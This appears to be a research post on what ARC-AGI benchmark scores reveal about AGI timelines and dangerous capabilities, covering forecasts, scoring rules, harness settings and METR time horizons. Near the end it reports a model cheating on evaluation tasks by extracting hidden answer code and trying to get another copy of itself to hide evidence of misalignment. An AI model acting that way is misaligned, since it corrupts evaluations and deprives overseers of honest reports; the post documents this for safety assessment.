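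Traders had the same problem with a market on which company would first reach 50%. One pointed out on Manifold that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 80% on the public games with a fairly simple harness. Another wanted to count only ARC Prize's leaderboard. OpenAI was first on the leaderboard, but Anthropic would have a claim if outside harnesses on public games counted. Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* had a sensible compromise, allowing general-purpose tools such as Claude Code but not software built specifically for ARC.

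### The AGI forecasts after o3

None of these questions shows whether ARC results changed anyone's AGI timeline, so it is better to look at forecasts of AGI itself. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, did this in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (January 2025). Kidd reported that after o3, the Metaculus median for AGI moved about a year earlier, to mid-2031, and Manifold's forecast moved from 2030 to 2029. But both forecasts had already been fluctuating, and the Metaculus median had ranged between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023.

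The Metaculus question that Kidd calls "Strong AGI" is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It requires a single system to pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car, and do well on exam and programming questions. Its median has moved both ways since o3:

| Date of forecast | Median date for general AI | Years away | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | January 2032 | 7.0 | Metaculus |
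| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | Metaculus |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | November 2030 | 4.3 | Metaculus |

An easier version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, had a median forecast of 11 December 2026 on the day after o3 was announced. By July 2026, 19 months later, the median had slipped nine months to 3 September 2027.

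### Why o3 didn't move them more

Kidd suggests that forecasters may have partly expected o3. Models had been writing out their reasoning for some time, and it was not a new idea that more inference compute (computation while a model works on a problem) could improve their answers. The 49% market price on a Grand Prize by the end of 2025 supports this. If traders thought an open-source system had about an even chance of reaching 85% on a small budget within a year, then 87.5% from a closed model on a huge budget was less of a shock. The Metaculus forecast of July 2026 for reaching 85% suggests o3 was more of a surprise, but it came from only four forecasters, so it is much weaker evidence.

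The one-year drop could also be noise. Two days after o3, forecasters' middle 50% of probability for general AI ran from July 2027 to April 2043, and one year is small compared with that range of almost 16 years. The median did fall further by February 2025, to April 2030, which was outside its previous range. Some forecasters may have taken a while to revise their answers after o3, or they may have been reacting to other news. By October, the median had moved back out to June 2033.

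A third explanation is that forecasters gave ARC little weight, and I think the later medians support this one best. The top ARC-AGI-2 score rose from about 3% in April 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026, yet the median forecast for general AI was more than two years later in March 2026 than in February 2025. Forecasters may have had other reasons to expect delays, and they might have moved their forecasts even later without the ARC results. But people who treated ARC as a main sign of progress toward AGI would probably have moved theirs earlier. Metaculus's definition also gives forecasters a reason to consider other abilities, because it includes assembling a model car, which a system might be unable to do even if it could solve every ARC puzzle.

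The median then moved earlier by almost two years between March and July 2026. Commercial models passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 during those months, but they were also improving at many other tasks, so the timing alone does not show that ARC results caused the shift. The largest jump on ARC-AGI-3 came with GPT-6 Astra in September, too late to explain the July median.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, also shortened his timeline that autumn, but he gave a different major reason, which was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

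Patel had interviewed Chollet about ARC-AGI in June 2024, and a conversation between Patel and one of Greenblatt's colleagues had inspired Greenblatt's attempt with GPT-4o. But the mathematics and the ARC results may not be independent evidence. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks that recent AI proofs and high ARC-AGI-3 scores both depend on working out goals, planning, memory and exploration. If that is right, Patel was partly responding to the same improvement that ARC-AGI-3 had measured. However, mathematicians had wanted some of the proofs for decades, so the proofs are more direct evidence than ARC scores that AI can do the work of human experts.

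## Whether ARC scores track capabilities that could be dangerous

A rising ARC score could mean that AGI is getting closer, or that AI models can do more harm. These are separate claims, though people often confuse them. A model could be good at breaking into computer systems but bad at unfamiliar games, or it could learn new games as fast as a person but be unable to carry out a research project. People who worry about AI pay particular attention to automated AI research, because AI that improves AI could speed up progress on every other ability, including the dangerous ones.

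### Greenblatt's case against ARC

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt argued that ARC is probably a poor measure of progress towards transformative AI, the kind of AI he worries about. He defines it as AI that can massively accelerate research and development.

His main reason was that a large gain from elicitation on ARC might not carry over to more important and realistic tasks. Six days of work on prompts and sampling had raised GPT-4o's score to 50%, but a better way of describing coloured grids would not help the model design an experiment.

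He also thought that ARC gave too much weight to vision, since better vision raises scores a lot but an AI could transform research without seeing well. He suggested adding text-only puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the test, concludes that perception does not limit the best models, citing Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when it used a specially built harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims the opposite in its full title, that perception and not planning determines how well models do on ARC-AGI-3. Since models receive the games as text, perception here means finding objects in a grid of numbers. A harness can do some of that work for the model, so the jump to 97.1% doesn't settle whether perception limits the model itself.

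Greenblatt was more excited about tests of whether AI can do the work of research scientists and engineers, such as the ones that METR, which evaluates AI models, was developing. (He disclosed conflicts of interest with METR.) METR now measures what it calls a time horizon. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to an AI agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. For GPT-5, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

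These tasks are much closer to AI research than grid puzzles are. But they are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Knoop and California's SB 1047

Greenblatt considered ARC a poor measure, but he also thought his result on it should make people more cautious, because of how others had used the low scores. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. According to Greenblatt, Knoop did so because he thought scaling language models, or making them bigger, would not get them to AGI. Greenblatt replied that anyone who opposes such bills for this reason had better be right, and should become more cautious with each new sign that scaling works.

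The low ARC scores had given people a reason to relax, and Greenblatt's result weakened that reason. This argument holds even if ARC does not measure danger. The result was not in itself a reason to think that GPT-4o could cause a catastrophe.

Greenblatt added in a footnote that Knoop's argument would be bad even if language models did not scale. As he described the bill, it applied only to companies that spent at least $100 million on a training run. Those companies would have to test for dangerous capabilities and take safety measures if the tests showed that the model could cause a catastrophe. If Knoop was right about scaling, the tests would find little and would cost very little compared with the training. This is a good reply to Knoop, though people could oppose the bill for other reasons.

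Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 and signed another, SB 53, in 2025. In *Scaling Laws*, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discuss what Wiener, a state senator, learned from SB 1047 before writing SB 53.

### How two settings tripled a score

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of simple puzzle games. The same model had beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed* and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1970s. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's attempt to find out why such a model scored so low.

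Memory was part of the answer. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. In long games, when the conversation grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the model's early moves.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with two changes. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and turned on compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

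OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but it uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex, and neither contains any hints about the games. That makes them different from the harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The Decoder reports that Chollet considers general-purpose settings fair if they are available to every customer, were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, and are reported along with the cost.

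The Decoder wrote that the 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but that comparison is unsound because OpenAI used the public games, which are easier than the ones behind official scores. Even with both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the average human tester, who scored 48% by OpenAI's estimate. So the model had trouble with these games, though far less than its official score implied, and it had still done original mathematics.

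### Ten actions against a hundred

The scoring formula can also make a model look weaker than it is. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores higher, at (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%, even though it didn't finish the game.

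A LessWrong user who had read the whole paper compared ARC Prize's headline, that humans solve 100% and AI scores below 1%, to p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives the desired result). The critic objected that the squared formula penalizes any performance below the human baseline, so a score is not very informative until a system is close to that baseline. ARC Prize had also refused to use harnesses, which the critic saw as the obvious next step for this kind of problem.

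The human results support part of this complaint. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many people attempted and solved each of the 25 public games. Across all the games, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%. On one game, only 2 of 14 people succeeded. As on ARC-AGI-2, the 100% figure is for the testers as a group, and most individuals would score well below it.

But squaring cannot explain why every model scored below 1% at launch. In official runs, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. (The agent in the example above would be stopped at 50 actions and score zero.) An agent that finishes a level just within this limit scores (1 ÷ 5)², or 4%, on that level, so any agent that finished every level would score at least about 4% overall. The models at launch must have failed almost every level after the easy first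 ones.

ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise systems that try everything until something works. This makes sense as part of a measure of learning efficiency, but it is less suitable for judging danger, because a model that needs ten times as many attempts as an expert to find a software flaw still finds it. Efficiency matters more in a live attack, where each failed attempt could alert the defenders.

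### GPT-6 Astra and freelance work

GPT-6 Astra's results raise the opposite problem. At maximum reasoning effort, it scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% with the provider adapter, which uses the two features OpenAI tested in July. At slightly lower effort, it reached 99.9% with the adapter. It also cost less that way, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. The adapter score is more relevant to questions about danger, because someone who wants to misuse a model will choose whichever settings work best.

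Yet Astra failed most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. A table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives Astra a score of about 21%. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had not published a result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically useful work.

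ARC Prize's description of the games in its post on Astra helps explain the gap. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. It called Astra a step change in what models can do, but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

The two tests partly agree. Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra on both, scoring 81.2% on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Scores on both tests have also risen very quickly. The best agent scored 2.5% on the index when Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, and the best ARC-AGI-3 score was below 1% the following March. Performance on freelance work doesn't measure danger either, but Astra's 21% is a good reason not to assume that a model with a near-perfect ARC score can do most work.

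### The case for a link

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to test four abilities that it considers essential for agents: exploring, building a model of how an environment works, setting goals, and planning. *ARC Prize 2025* also mentions memory. These abilities could also help with harmful tasks. An AI attacking an unfamiliar computer network would have to probe it, work out how the parts connect, choose a target, and plan a route. Astra wrote down the games' rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand to keep track of them, which could be useful in almost any unfamiliar system.

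The games test goal-setting only in a narrow sense, however. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so the model only has to discover what winning involves. A high score does not show that a model would adopt goals of its own, which is what worries many people who fear losing control of AI.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize also says that its first two tests signalled the arrival of reasoning models and coding agents between late 2024 and late 2025. o3's jump on ARC-AGI-1 did come before coding agents became widely useful, which is probably the best evidence that ARC can give early warning. But o3's mathematics and programming results would have given much the same warning.

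The same paper says reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough knowledge and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Programming often meets both conditions, and so does much hacking, since an exploit either works or fails. If ARC Prize is right, models could become dangerous in these fields while still doing badly on unfamiliar games. A low ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore little reassurance, though a high one is still some reason for concern.

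### What the correlations show

Models that do well on ARC generally do well on other tests, as we would expect if ARC measured something that matters for many tasks. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which introduces a test based on detective stories, reports correlations between ARC and three other measures. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Other test | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
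|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Watson & Holmes (detective stories) | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Chatbot Arena (people vote for the better answer) | 0.51 | 0.47 |

These figures are less impressive than they look because most AI tests correlate with each other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared model rankings across a range of tests and found a median correlation of 0.73. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so two unrelated tests will produce similar rankings if they cover models from several years.

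Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. A single underlying ability may drive them all, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at the same time. The first would make ARC much more informative about danger, since whatever raised a model's ARC score would also make it better at hacking or AI research. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the second. Claude models were unusually good at agentic tasks but not at advanced mathematics, which fits with Anthropic having concentrated on coding.

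Another result supports Greenblatt's worry about vision. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gave models a picture-based test of abstract patterns, adapted from a human intelligence test. Scores on this test correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 scores, but at only 0.09 with an average of general benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 may therefore partly measure a visual skill that matters little elsewhere. However, the 0.87 correlation comes from only six models, and its 95% confidence interval, by a standard calculation, is roughly 0.2 to 0.99.

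For AI research, METR's time horizon is the more useful comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that a typical single benchmark explained about 62% of the variation in time horizons, less than a combined score from many benchmarks did. No benchmark had more than 13 models in common with METR's data, so the apparent differences between benchmarks could easily be noise.

In one case, an ARC score seems to have helped predict a result from METR. In February 2026, an EA Forum user tried to predict METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 from other test scores, including ARC-AGI-2. The user's Twitter followers expected 7.9 hours. The calculation gave a far higher figure, largely because of the ARC score, but the user distrusted it and guessed about 8.7 hours. Aigazine reported that METR's first estimate was about 14.5 hours, so the ARC score had moved the calculation in the right direction.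 But METR's 95% interval ran from 6 to nearly 98 hours, which also includes the lower guesses.

### What forecasters and safety evaluators use instead

Some forecasters base their AGI timelines directly on METR's measure. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold per year, up from about threefold before 2024. It says this pace suggests AGI could be close, with a median estimate of three years away, though it predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

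METR also helps judge whether models have reached the danger levels that AI companies set. In June 2026, METR (2026) concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

The time horizon contributed less to this conclusion than one might expect, because the model cheated so often. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted such attempts:

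- As failures, the horizon was about 11.3 hours.
- Left out of the data, it was 71 hours.
- As successes, it was more than 270 hours.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Greenblatt was right that tests of engineering work are more direct than ARC, but by mid-2026 the strongest models were hard to measure with those tests too.

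The cheating is also a warning sign in itself. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers don't want. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, but warned that a later model with fewer visible problems might have learned to hide them. In its 2025 report, ARC Prize listed alignment among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 would require. The final paper's list of four abilities does not include it, and the score depends only on which levels an agent finishes and how many actions it uses.
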